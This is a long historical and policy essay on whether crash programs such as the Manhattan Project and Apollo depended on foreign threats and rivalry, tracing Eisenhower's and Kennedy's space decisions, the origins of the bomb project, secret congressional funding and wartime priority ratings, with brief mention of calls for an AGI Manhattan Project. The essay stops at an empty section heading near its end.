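# Foreign threat and rivalry as the source of political priority for crash programs

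## The claim that crash programs need an enemy

A crash program is a large technical project in which a government accepts higher cost and more waste in order to finish sooner. The two famous examples are the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Project Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. American leaders began both fearing that a hostile state would get ahead. Many people have concluded from this that governments are willing to pay for such projects only when they face a war or a rival.

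The lesson matters because people keep asking for new Manhattan Projects. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter called the effort to solve the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". In January 2009 the US House of Representatives received a bill titled New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, and in June it rejected an amendment containing the bill's text, 172 to 256. Stine (2009) describes both episodes in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans), as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Carter used the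 language of war because he had no foreign army to point to, whereas the commission could point to China.

### What the words mean

A megaproject is a single technical undertaking that costs billions of dollars and takes years to complete. The claim that crash programs need an enemy applies only to megaprojects that governments run in a hurry, which excludes the Hubble Space Telescope. It does apply to the Manhattan Project, whose managers were unsure which of two bomb fuels they could make in quantity, so they built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington State at the same time.

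Political priority is a standing decision by those in power that a program gets money, people and materials ahead of competing claims. In February 1944, for example, the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what amounted to unlimited funding for the bomb, even though every other weapon in the war had a claim on the same money. The decision has to be a standing one because a megaproject needs new money every year, often for a decade after a president announces the goal.

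An external threat is harm that a government expects from a foreign state. It can be military, like a German atomic bomb, or economic, like the Arab oil embargo of 1973. In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor includes only these two kinds. The definition covers Apollo only if it also includes loss of prestige, because a Soviet Moon landing would have done Americans little physical or economic harm. But almost any foreign success can then count as a threat, and it becomes very hard to find a crash program that lacked one.

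Rivalry is a lasting contest in which each state judges its position by comparison with the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in this sense for most of the Cold War. When the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space in April 1961, for example, Americans saw it as an American defeat.

Threat perception is what decision-makers believe about a threat, and it may differ from the facts. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, describes a well-known case, the "missile gap". In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A new American estimate in 1961 put the number at four. Governments budget according to what they believe, so the earlier overestimate mattered much more for starting a program than the actual number of missiles did.

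### Two programs and a satellite

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946. Scientists had warned since 1939 that Germany might be building an atomic weapon. President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved the American bomb in January 1942, a month after the United States entered the war, and gave his final approval that December. The project's scientists tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

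The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The alarm in the United States led to the creation of NASA, the civilian space agency, the next year.

Apollo became a commitment to reach the Moon in May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man there and bringing him back by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 achieved this in July 1969, and the last crew landed on the Moon in December 1972.

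### Four claims in one

People who cite these programs as proof that big projects need an enemy tend to mean several things at once:

1. A threat is needed to start a crash program.
2. A threat is enough to start one.
3. A threat makes the program succeed technically.
4. A threat keeps support alive until the end.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A single crash program without an enemy would disprove the claim that a threat is necessary. Apollo can't disprove it, because Apollo had an enemy. A frightened government that built nothing would count against the claim that a threat is enough. Testing whether threats make engineers succeed requires looking at threatened programs that failed, and the usual two examples are remembered because they succeeded. Testing whether a threat sustains support requires evidence from the years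 after the decision, when the initial alarm has faded and other causes compete for the money.

The Soviet lead in space was not enough to start a Moon program under President Dwight Eisenhower, though it may still have been necessary to start one under Kennedy. *Managing America to the Moon*, Lambright's study of how NASA's leaders ran Apollo, recounts that the idea of a lunar program was already in NASA's plans under Eisenhower. Sputnik had made the Soviet lead public by then, but Eisenhower did not want NASA to propose such a program. Kennedy did want it, after Gagarin's flight and the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had embarrassed him within days of each other.

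The claim that a big enough threat will produce a crash program can't be tested if the only measure of a threat's size is whether a government reacted to it. Defenders of the claim can say that the threat was bigger in 1961, with a man in orbit instead of a small satellite, and they may be right. But without a separate measure of size, they could explain any case this way.

Germany in 1942 is harder to explain away. It was at war with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, yet in June of that year its government considered a full-scale bomb program and decided against it. According to Belfield, the main reasons were that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years and arrive too late to affect the war, and that the armaments industry needed the raw materials and workers elsewhere. The threat was so immediate that fighting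 the war took the resources a crash program would have required.

The other two claims also look weaker when we consider more than the winners. The Soviet space program had an American rival but still fell into trouble in the mid-1960s after its leading designer died. Both countries faced a rival, so rivalry by itself cannot explain why one of them reached the Moon. Support for the Manhattan Project also outlasted its original reason, the fear of a German bomb, which was gone by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States was still fighting Japan, so this shows only that a crash program can continue after the enemy that prompted it is gone, not that it can continue without any enemy.

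### Leaders and the public

A country can fear an enemy without its public wanting a particular crash program. The Manhattan Project had overwhelming priority among the few leaders who knew about it, but it had no public support because the public did not know it existed. Most of Congress did not know either. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who inquired about it from asking questions or visiting its sites. According to the accounts that the Congressional Research Service briefing draws on, the congressional leaders who approved open-ended funding in 1944 "remained completely in the dark" about what the money was for.

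Public opinion still helped the bomb indirectly. Americans backed the war, and Roosevelt and Congress could count on that support for the whole war effort, including its secret parts. A government already at war can hide a crash program inside a cause that voters accept, which is much harder to do in peacetime, at least with a program as large as building a Moon rocket.

Apollo was a public program. Kennedy's decision made it a presidential priority, and public alarm over Soviet space flights briefly gave it popular support. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, did not trust either to last. Before Kennedy announced the goal, Webb warned Vice President Lyndon Johnson that a Moon landing would need political backing throughout the decade. He regarded the decision as a beginning, rather than the national "commitment" some people spoke of, with a brief honeymoon in which he could get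 the work moving.

Who has to be convinced of a threat depends on whether the program is secret or public. For the Manhattan Project, only the president and a small circle around him had to be convinced that Germany might build a bomb, and a letter or a private briefing could do that. Nobody outside the circle could check whether the fear was sound. For Apollo, people were persuaded by events that everyone could follow in the newspapers, and NASA had to defend its budget before Congress every year, whatever the Soviet Union was doing at the time.

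### Who argues what

Taylor (2016) makes the broadest case for the power of threats in *The Politics of Innovation*. He argues that a country's strength in science and technology depends on the balance between its rivalries at home and the threats it faces from abroad. He calls the favorable condition, in which the foreign threats weigh more, "creative insecurity". In a passage published by Georgia Tech, his university, he wrote that progress creates losers, who use politics to slow it down. On his theory, innovation should therefore run faster where the danger from abroad outweighs those domestic quarrels. His evidence concerns the innovation record of whole countries over decades, so even if he is right, a single crash program might not need an enemy.

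Stine, writing for the Congressional Research Service, accepts that perceived threats compelled policymakers to support both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. She notes that the same thing did not happen with energy, despite two oil shocks, a president talking about war, and research programs that cost more in total than either project, but over 35 years. She argues that a threat has to turn into one concrete goal, and that it helps when the government itself is the customer. Building a bomb and landing on the Moon were each a single goal, and the government was the customer for both. Energy research had to make energy clean, affordable and reliable, goals that sometimes conflicted, and private buyers would decide whether to use the results.

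The innovation scholars Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) reach a similar view by a different argument in *Public R&D and social challenges*. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each aimed at a particular technical capability, ended once they achieved it, and delivered it to the agency that had funded the work. Climate change and disease have none of these features, so the scholars reject both programs as models for addressing them. Their comparison hardly mentions an enemy. If they are right, part of what people credit to the enemy is due to the kind of task the enemy happened to prompt.

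Lambright emphasizes what happens after a crash program starts. He denies that a "mystical" national commitment carried Apollo to the Moon. In his account, the consensus of 1961 was brief, and it gave NASA's leaders a year or two to sign the major contracts, hire managers and found a new center near Houston, the home of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget. NASA also had to build and keep repairing a more lasting support coalition, meaning the officials, legislators, firms and regions whose backing keeps a program funded. The Soviet threat created the opportunity for Apollo, he says, but people who were good at politics had to sustain support for the next eight years.

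Belfield worries that the threat behind a crash program may not be real. He thinks it reasonable to assume that the United States would not have rushed to build the bomb if many scientists had not feared a German one, or rushed to build missiles if its experts had not believed in the missile gap. That puts him close to the view that a crash program needs a threat. But Germany had turned away from a bomb program in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against a large missile build-up in 1958. He therefore judges that the main effect of both American efforts was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner, the bomb perhaps by a decade. His estimates of the time gained are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The evidence that the United States misjudged both rivals is stronger, and it is enough to show that a mistaken belief in a threat can start a crash program.

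Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, sees the same danger today. He states his position in the headline of his article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one of his co-authors quotes him calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", in part because it could bring about the race it describes.

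## How a foreign threat becomes a decision to build

Governments often face foreign threats but rarely start crash programs in response. Usually something alarming has to happen first, and people in power have to decide that it matters. Someone must have a project ready that looks like an answer, a leader must want it enough to fight for it, and the legislature must fund it. The process can stop at any of these steps.

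In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why the steps so rarely come together. After interviewing people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington, he concluded that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop independently. Specialists refine a favorite solution for years without interest from anyone in power. Public alarm rises and falls whether or not anyone has a solution. Elections replace leaders for reasons unrelated to either. Occasionally, a problem, a ready solution and a political motive briefly coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window, and supporters of a proposal who miss one may wait years for another.

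A foreign shock can supply the problem and sometimes the motive, but not a workable plan, at least not within weeks. A weakness of Kingdon's idea is that once a government has decided something, anyone can say that a window must have been open. For Apollo, we can avoid this by using memos, minutes and reports from the time to date the problem, the motive and the plan separately and see what was missing when a president said no.

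### Sputnik without a Moon program

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American officials had to decide what it meant. Vice President Richard Nixon gave two rather different answers within a week. *Presidents, Politics, and Policy* (Fusco 2012), a master's thesis on presidential space decisions, quotes both. On 12 October, Nixon told an audience in Oklahoma City that the satellite had made Russia "not one iota stronger." On 15 October, he said in San Francisco that the country could make no greater mistake than to dismiss Sputnik as a scientific stunt. Between the two speeches, the press and the administration's opponents had kept up their attacks.

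President Eisenhower cared about long-range missiles and reconnaissance satellites, and he disliked the cost of crash programs. After Sputnik, the United States launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958, Congress passed a space act that July, and NASA opened on 1 October with instructions to put a man into orbit under Project Mercury. The shock of Sputnik thus led to a decision to build, but the resulting program was much smaller than Apollo.

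NASA did not yet exist in the months after Sputnik, so it also had no Moon program to offer. Logsdon recounts in *Project Apollo* that its planners took up the idea in May 1959. At the first meeting of a committee on human spaceflight, some members wanted to aim for a landing and others for a flight around the Moon. George Low, who ran human spaceflight at headquarters, favored the landing, with intermediate steps, because he thought it would be "easier to sell". He lobbied the others, and they agreed in late June. NASA's long-range plan of that December put a flight to the Moon "beyond 1970". In July 1960 Low told a conference of aerospace companies about a new spacecraft called Apollo, but admitted that the program did not have official approval.

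When NASA asked for money to study the Apollo spacecraft, Eisenhower had his science adviser organize a review of the agency's plans. A panel under the chemist Donald Hornig delivered it on 16 December 1960. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) estimated that a flight around the Moon would cost about $8 billion and that a landing would cost another $26 to $38 billion and could not happen until about 1975. The panel saw a political case for sending people into space, but no purely scientific one. It wrote that the "most impelling reason" for the space effort was an international situation in which the United States had to demonstrate its technological abilities.

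Eisenhower's own advisers therefore gave him the argument from rivalry, but it did not persuade him. When someone at the briefing compared the Moon program to the voyages of Columbus, which Queen Isabella had financed, he replied that he was not about to "hock his jewels". Logsdon, in *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*, quotes a blunter remark from the same occasion, from the published diary of NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan: the president "couldn't care less whether a man ever reached the moon".

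Eisenhower refused to join a race to the Moon because it failed a test set in a January 1960 policy statement. Planners were to reduce the psychological advantage that the Soviet Union had gained from space, but only through projects that had military, scientific or technological value of their own. Eisenhower accepted that the United States was in a contest and was losing some prestige, but he did not think the prestige was worth tens of billions of dollars.

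Others in Eisenhower's administration might have spent more on space than he did. According to meeting notes that Fusco quotes, Vice President Nixon told outside advisers in September 1959 that political motives in space outranked scientific ones. He expected the uncommitted nations to watch the two superpowers in the mid-1960s and judge which system suited them. Kennedy's advisers made a very similar case in 1961.

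### From Gagarin's flight to the speech of 25 May

Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961 with no plan to go to the Moon. In December, one adviser had asked him whether the United States should get out of the race for "Sputnik-type firsts". A committee under Jerome Wiesner, soon to be his science adviser, told him to stop advertising Mercury as the main goal in space. In his inaugural address, Kennedy invited the Soviet Union to explore the stars with the United States, and he then had Wiesner look for projects the two countries could do together.

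On 22 March the new head of NASA, James Webb, asked Kennedy to restore the money for the Apollo spacecraft that Eisenhower had cut. He argued that the Soviets had shown how well space worked as a symbol of scientific progress, and that the United States could not win back its lost prestige without bigger rockets. Kennedy gave him $114 million more for rockets but would not approve the money for the spacecraft. He seems to have meant to settle the matter in the next budget, at the end of the year.

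Three weeks later, on 12 April, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev dared the capitalist countries to catch up, and the American public and Congress demanded a response. Kennedy met his advisers on 14 April, with a magazine reporter in the room. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, said that catching up might take a crash program on the scale of the Manhattan Project and cost as much as $40 billion. By the reporter's account, Kennedy wanted someone to tell him how to catch up and said there was "nothing more important", but he did not commit himself.

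The Bay of Pigs invasion began on 17 April and collapsed within days. Logsdon thinks it reinforced Kennedy's need for something positive. Dwayne Day, in NASA's *Background and Analysis* of a later White House meeting, calls its influence possible but less clear than that of Gagarin's flight. Gagarin's flight was probably the main influence, since Kennedy was already asking how to catch up three days before the landing in Cuba, but the failed invasion may well have made him less patient. Cuba and space policy were both on the National Security Council's agenda for 22 April, according to its list *NSC Meetings*.

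In *Memorandum for Vice President*, dated 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it. He also asked whether any other program promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He wanted a contest that Americans had a chance of winning, and he left others to propose one.

The engineers' answer depended on rocket size. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket development, wrote to Johnson on 29 April that the Soviets could put a small laboratory into orbit that year with the rocket they had, so the United States had no good chance of beating them to it. The Soviets might also send one man around the Moon by 1962 or 1963 if they accepted more risk to his life. But landing on the Moon and returning would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviets' best. The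 United States had no such rocket, and the Soviets probably had none either. Both sides would have to build one, which made the Soviet head start much less useful. Von Braun thought the United States had an "excellent chance" of landing first, in 1967 or 1968, with an all-out crash program.

The Moon was the target because it was far enough away. NASA could propose a landing quickly because Low's group had already reported in February that one needed no invention or breakthrough and could take place between 1968 and 1971. Kennedy approved plans that already existed, and Logsdon, in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, rejects the story that officials invented the idea over a weekend in May.

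Johnson had to present a Soviet flight as an American problem large enough to justify the expense. In his first report to Kennedy, *Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961), dated 28 April, he wrote that other nations would tend to align themselves with the country they expected to lead the world, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. He warned that if the United States did not make a strong effort now, the Soviet lead would soon be too large to overcome. He gave no evidence in the memo for his theory of how foreign governments pick sides.

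Johnson did not consult a neutral group. It included NASA officials, an Air Force general, von Braun and a Houston construction executive, and few of them had reason to argue for a smaller program. On 3 May he brought them together with the two senators who mattered most on space, the Democrat Robert Kerr and the Republican Styles Bridges. According to the minutes, Webb wanted a commitment to future funding before he recommended anything, because it would be a "national disgrace" to begin and then run out of money. Johnson replied that Congress voted money one year at a time, as it did for a big dam, and that Webb would have to keep persuading people. He also said he would wait a month, if necessary, for people to get "guts enough" to make solid recommendations. Kerr promised to share the burden if the president was behind the program, but said he would back out if the president was not convinced.

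Webb changed his mind within days. On 5 May Alan Shepard became the first American in space, on a short suborbital flight, and the public was delighted. The same day Johnson learned that he was leaving for Southeast Asia the following week, and he asked for a recommendation before he went. NASA and the Defense Department wrote it over the weekend. Webb and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, signed the covering letter on Monday, 8 May.

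Webb and McNamara dropped Eisenhower's rule. They wrote that major successes in space bring national prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value is "marginal or economically unjustified". They called civilian projects such as exploring the Moon part of the battle along the "fluid front of the cold war". They admitted that they did not know whether the Soviets were planning a Moon landing, but recommended an American one anyway, arguing that it was "better for us to get there second than not at all". Johnson passed the report on unchanged, and Kennedy accepted it on 10 May, four weeks after Gagarin's flight and seven weeks after he had declined to fund the spacecraft.

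He announced the goal to Congress on 25 May. Drafts of the speech had included 1967 as a possible deadline, the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, when many people expected a spectacular Soviet feat. His advisers persuaded him to leave some margin and say "before this decade is out". Getting the money was the easiest step, at least in the first year. Congress quickly approved more than half a billion dollars extra for NASA. Kerr and Bridges had already promised their help, and Brooks (1961), *Recommendations re the National Space Program*, which the chairman of the House space committee sent to Johnson, had urged a strong civilian effort that would show "unequivocal leadership".

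### One rival, two refusals and a commitment

The Soviet Union was the rival both when Eisenhower refused and when Kennedy committed five months later, so something besides rivalry must have changed. The usual explanation is that a bold president replaced a cautious one.

The contrast between Eisenhower and Kennedy is weaker than it looks. Eisenhower never had a fresh shock and a finished lunar proposal at the same time. NASA did not exist when Sputnik went up. He first learned of the agency's lunar plans in May 1960, two and a half years after Sputnik, and he had a month left in office by the time the Hornig panel had reviewed them. Kennedy had both the rival and the proposal in March 1961 and still put off the decision. Both presidents turned down the money when no recent Soviet triumph was pressing them to act.

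Eisenhower probably would not have committed to a Moon landing after Gagarin's flight. He had kept his spending modest after Sputnik, which caused at least as much alarm, and his policy of January 1960 ruled out buying prestige for its own sake. But we can't test this, because each shock came under a different president, and Eisenhower and Kennedy differed in age, party, experience and how long they had left to serve.

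Kennedy also had more to gain from a dramatic project than Eisenhower did. He had won the election by promising to get the country moving again, as Lambright points out, and by the third week of April he had two public embarrassments to overcome. Eisenhower had much less to prove, since he had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and was retiring.

Better technical news does not explain the change. Cost estimates still varied widely. Low's group had estimated $7 billion in February, but two days after Gagarin's flight Kennedy heard Dryden's figure of $40 billion, the top of the range that had horrified Eisenhower. Compton (1989) notes in *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of lunar exploration, that Kennedy's science advisers, like Eisenhower's, did not think human spaceflight would produce results to match those of other space programs.

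Kennedy learned little from Gagarin's flight. Wiesner's committee had warned him in January 1961 that the United States was very unlikely to be first in putting a man into orbit. The flight confirmed that forecast, but it also made doing nothing politically harder, because voters, legislators and foreign governments had now all seen the Soviets win. Kennedy reversed his policy that April even though the estimated threat had hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that governments respond to the size of a threat.

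### "I'm not that interested in space"

Kennedy's own explanation survives on tape. On 21 November 1962, he secretly recorded a Cabinet Room meeting with Webb and other officials about NASA's budget. NASA released a transcript in August 2001, and newspapers focused on one remark he made to Webb, "I'm not that interested in space."

Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records an argument over whether more money would speed up the Moon landing. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wanted about $440 million more that year, which he thought would move the target date for the first landing from October to May 1967. Webb doubted that the money would save much time. Kennedy then asked him whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said, "No, sir, I do not." He thought it was one of several.

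Kennedy said that other programs could slip by six or nine months without strategic harm, but that the Moon program mattered for "international political reasons" and was a race, whether they liked it or not. Coming second, he said, would be "like being second any time". This standard was stricter than the one on which he had approved the program, because Webb's May 1961 report had said that reaching the Moon second was better than not reaching it at all.

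Kennedy noted that the government was spending $7 million on turning salt water into fresh water and $7 billion on space, a difference he thought only defense and the Soviet challenge could justify. He wanted NASA's work tied to "getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians". In what became a famous remark, he said that the government should not be spending this kind of money unless the Moon was clearly the top priority, because he was not that interested in space. He added that space was good, that the country ought to know about it, and that he would spend "reasonable amounts" on it. But he said these expenditures were wrecking the budget, and in his opinion the only justification for them was the hope of beating the Soviets after starting behind.

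Day calls this the bluntest statement of Kennedy's motives. Logsdon, introducing the transcript in Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*, thinks Kennedy was referring mainly to the results of space science, not dismissing the whole space program. The two readings are compatible. Kennedy thought space research was worth a modest sum, which would not have paid for Apollo, and that beating the Soviets was worth billions of dollars a year.

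Kennedy made the remark in one heated conversation eighteen months after the decision, and he may have exaggerated to move a stubborn official. But the remark fits what he did. He had held back the money for the spacecraft before Gagarin flew. On 3 and 4 June 1961, about ten days after his speech to Congress, he met Khrushchev in Vienna and suggested that they go to the Moon together, which was a strange offer if he simply wanted his own country to explore space. Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy returned to the idea in 1963, when he had new doubts about the program.

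Webb agreed with Kennedy about the rivalry. He told him that the president might have had less success in the Cuban missile crisis, a month earlier, if John Glenn's orbital flight had not shown what American technology could do. But Webb objected to defining the contest as a single landing. He wanted the United States to be preeminent in space generally, and some of his reasons were practical. Nobody knew whether people could function for long without gravity, so NASA might fail at the one thing the president had declared most important. Apollo also benefited from work outside the program. For instance, engineers working on the troubled Centaur rocket were learning to handle the liquid hydrogen that the Moon rocket's upper stages would burn. And Webb expected to lose support among the "brainy people" in industry and the universities if the landing took priority over everything else.

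Kennedy asked Webb to put his views in a letter, which Webb sent on 30 November. The president eventually accepted his main points. He did not ask Congress for the extra $440 million, and by the summer of 1963 he was speaking publicly of preeminence too. The wish to beat the Soviets explains why Kennedy was paying for Apollo, but even he would not pay for every possible gain in speed. He may have been wise, since Day doubts that the money would have brought the landing forward. The lunar module was not ready until the summer of 1969, and technical problems that money could not solve had held up its designers.

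### The bomb had a motive before it had a plan

The atomic bomb project developed in nearly the opposite order, without a public shock. In early 1939 physicists learned from work in Berlin that uranium atoms could split and release energy, and several saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would get there first. He helped draft a letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. It warned of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

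Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president, delivered the letter on 11 October, six weeks into the war in Europe. Roosevelt took it seriously enough to set up a committee on uranium. The committee's first grant for experiments was $6,000.

For the next two years the American effort stayed small, although the danger grew as Germany conquered France in June 1940 and invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Roosevelt lacked a project that anyone could confidently recommend. Einstein had written in his letter that a bomb might be too heavy for an airplane and would have to travel by boat. As late as May 1941, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told the government not to expect a bomb before 1945. Officials were preparing for a war they might have to fight much sooner, and they had better uses for the money.

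British research supplied the missing evidence that a bomb was feasible. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, might need only about a kilogram of it. Their figure was much too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It estimated that 25 pounds of material would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

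Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, saw the British conclusions that summer. On 9 October 1941 he described them to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, and to get his permission before starting production. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

The timing suggests that Roosevelt's decision depended more on evidence that a bomb was feasible than on fear of Germany. He had heard about a German bomb in 1939 and spent almost nothing, but he acted within months of the British finding that a bomb was possible and could be ready in time to affect the war. By then the United States was also rearming, and Bush had gained a new agency and direct access to the president in June 1941. But without the British calculations, Bush would have had little to propose.

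Fear of Germany still mattered a good deal, but earlier and among different people, because it helped to produce the evidence that then persuaded Roosevelt. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum because they worried that Germany might already be developing an atomic bomb, and Britain paid to check their work while German bombers were attacking its cities. In a peaceful decade, somebody would presumably have done the same calculation eventually, but a government seems unlikely to have hurried to act on it.

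In both Apollo and the atomic bomb program, a foreign rival could supply a reason to build but not the technical case. The technical case for Apollo was ready before a president had a reason to fund it, whereas the reason to build the bomb existed in 1939, two years before the technical case. In October 1941 Roosevelt approved only an urgent investigation. He approved building the bomb during 1942, when the United States was already at war, so we cannot tell whether fear of Germany and a promising British report would have been enough to make a country at peace spend the $2 billion that the bomb eventually cost.

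## What political priority buys

President Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb his final approval in December 1942, but the project still had to compete with other war programs for steel, copper and engineers. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a scientific adviser to the project, thought it could never have succeeded without first claim on workers and materials. He was sure of this in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant’s Interview* (1965), though he admitted he had forgotten most of the meetings. He also said that officials had to grant the priorities "almost entirely on faith". People arguing for ships or aircraft could at least explain what those were for.

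### Money with few questions

At first, the bomb's managers avoided Congress. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that defending a budget request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. The early money therefore came from Roosevelt's discretionary funds. Later the War Department used money Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production".

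By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than officials could take from other budgets. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how they got it from Congress. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked House leaders to approve the money, hide it and discourage questions. A few senators were brought in at a separate meeting. Congress then passed a military spending bill that included $800 million for the bomb under "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew, and Edmondson found no one who asked about the item in the floor debates.

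This was the "blank check" of February 1944. Stine's briefing for the Congressional Research Service repeats the claim that the leaders did not know what they were funding, but Edmondson's evidence suggests that at least some of them knew. Senator Elmer Thomas wrote in his memoir that he was astonished to hear about a bomb that a single plane could drop and that had tens of thousands of times the power of TNT. The leaders were much less able to judge whether the bomb would work or what it should cost.

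In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) told Secretary Stimson that members of Congress were growing restless about the Manhattan Project's size and cost. Patterson had just asked a House subcommittee to let him move more money to the project. He had told its members that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, and had refused to answer several of their questions. They did not object, but Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

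Stine puts the original estimate for the Manhattan Project at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost at $2.2 billion through 1946, about fifteen times as much. Wellerstein finds only a fivefold increase because he starts from $400 million, a guess Bush gave Roosevelt. The report behind Roosevelt's approval in December 1942 itemized $500 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The $148 million estimate probably described a smaller project than the one the Army built, so it would be unfair to call the whole increase an overrun. But even a fivefold increase would normally bring hearings and calls for cancellation.

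Wellerstein argues that secrecy hid the rising cost, and I think he is right to separate secrecy from priority. Apollo had priority without secrecy, so Congress could see what it cost.

### First claim on materials and people

During the war, a federal agency called the War Production Board controlled which work factories did first. Each purchase order carried a rating, and manufacturers had to put higher-rated orders ahead of lower-rated ones. The top rating was AAA, followed by AA-1, AA-2 and so on.

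According to *General Groves takes charge*, a short history from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, General Groves got the Manhattan Project its AAA priority rating on 19 September 1942, two days after taking over. He brought a letter for Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, to sign. Nelson resisted, but signed after Groves threatened to go to Roosevelt.

Groves got AAA priority only for individual items. The Army's own history, by the Manhattan District (1947), shows that the project as a whole had an AA-3 rating from July 1942, the same as other war construction, and did not reach AA-1 until July 1944. But from 26 September 1942, the project could assign an AAA rating to any single item that would otherwise arrive too late. The ordinary overall rating helped keep the project secret. The military chiefs were also reserving the ratings just below AAA for programs such as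 landing craft, aircraft and rubber.

In early 1943, for example, the project needed $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric, but about 80 percent of the company's orders already had AA-1 ratings. An AA-3 order would have waited behind them, so the project's officers raised the order's rating to AAA.

The Manhattan Project used AAA priority ratings on just over $77 million of purchases by March 1946, less than 4 percent of its cost. But for five months in 1944 and 1945, it accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA orders, a larger share than either the rest of the Army or all users outside the Army combined. A plant that costs hundreds of millions of dollars can stand idle for lack of a few pumps or switches, so getting a small number of parts ahead of other buyers can save months.

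The AAA rating was useful because it was rare. If every order had one, factories would again have no way to tell which to fill first. Ferdinand Eberstadt, who coordinated military purchasing, warned Groves against misusing the rating.

The project's officers often looked for ways around a shortage before taking supplies from someone else. They needed copper for the giant magnets at one of the uranium plants, but taking enough would have cut into artillery shell production. The Treasury lent them silver instead, which also conducts electricity well. The officers first estimated that they needed 6,000 tons but ended up needing about 14,700. When the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools in 1944, the officers found them at a Long Island aircraft factory that was losing its contracts and stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from taking them.

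The competition for people was just as serious. In May 1944 Patterson wrote that finishing the project's plants had a priority "above that of any other activity". About 120,000 people worked at its sites in early 1945. Conant remembered pulling scientists out of other laboratories for Los Alamos and hearing a good deal of grumbling from people who knew only that a mysterious project was interfering with their work.

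A government can shift resources to a crash program only if it still has some available. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) notes that Japan's atomic research could not keep a high priority as shortages grew.

Kennedy gave the Moon landing a formal rank on 11 April 1962, almost eleven months after he announced the goal. The subject line of the National Archives' *National Security Action Memorandum No. 144* (1962) assigns Apollo the "highest national priority". The JFK Library's file for *Assignment of Highest National Priority to the APOLLO Manned Lunar Landing Program* (1962) shows that copies went to Johnson, Webb and the secretaries of defense and commerce. The order could help NASA compete with other federal programs, but it could not provide funding. It also did not settle NASA's internal priorities, which Webb and Kennedy were still arguing about that November.

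### Why several routes can be worth paying for

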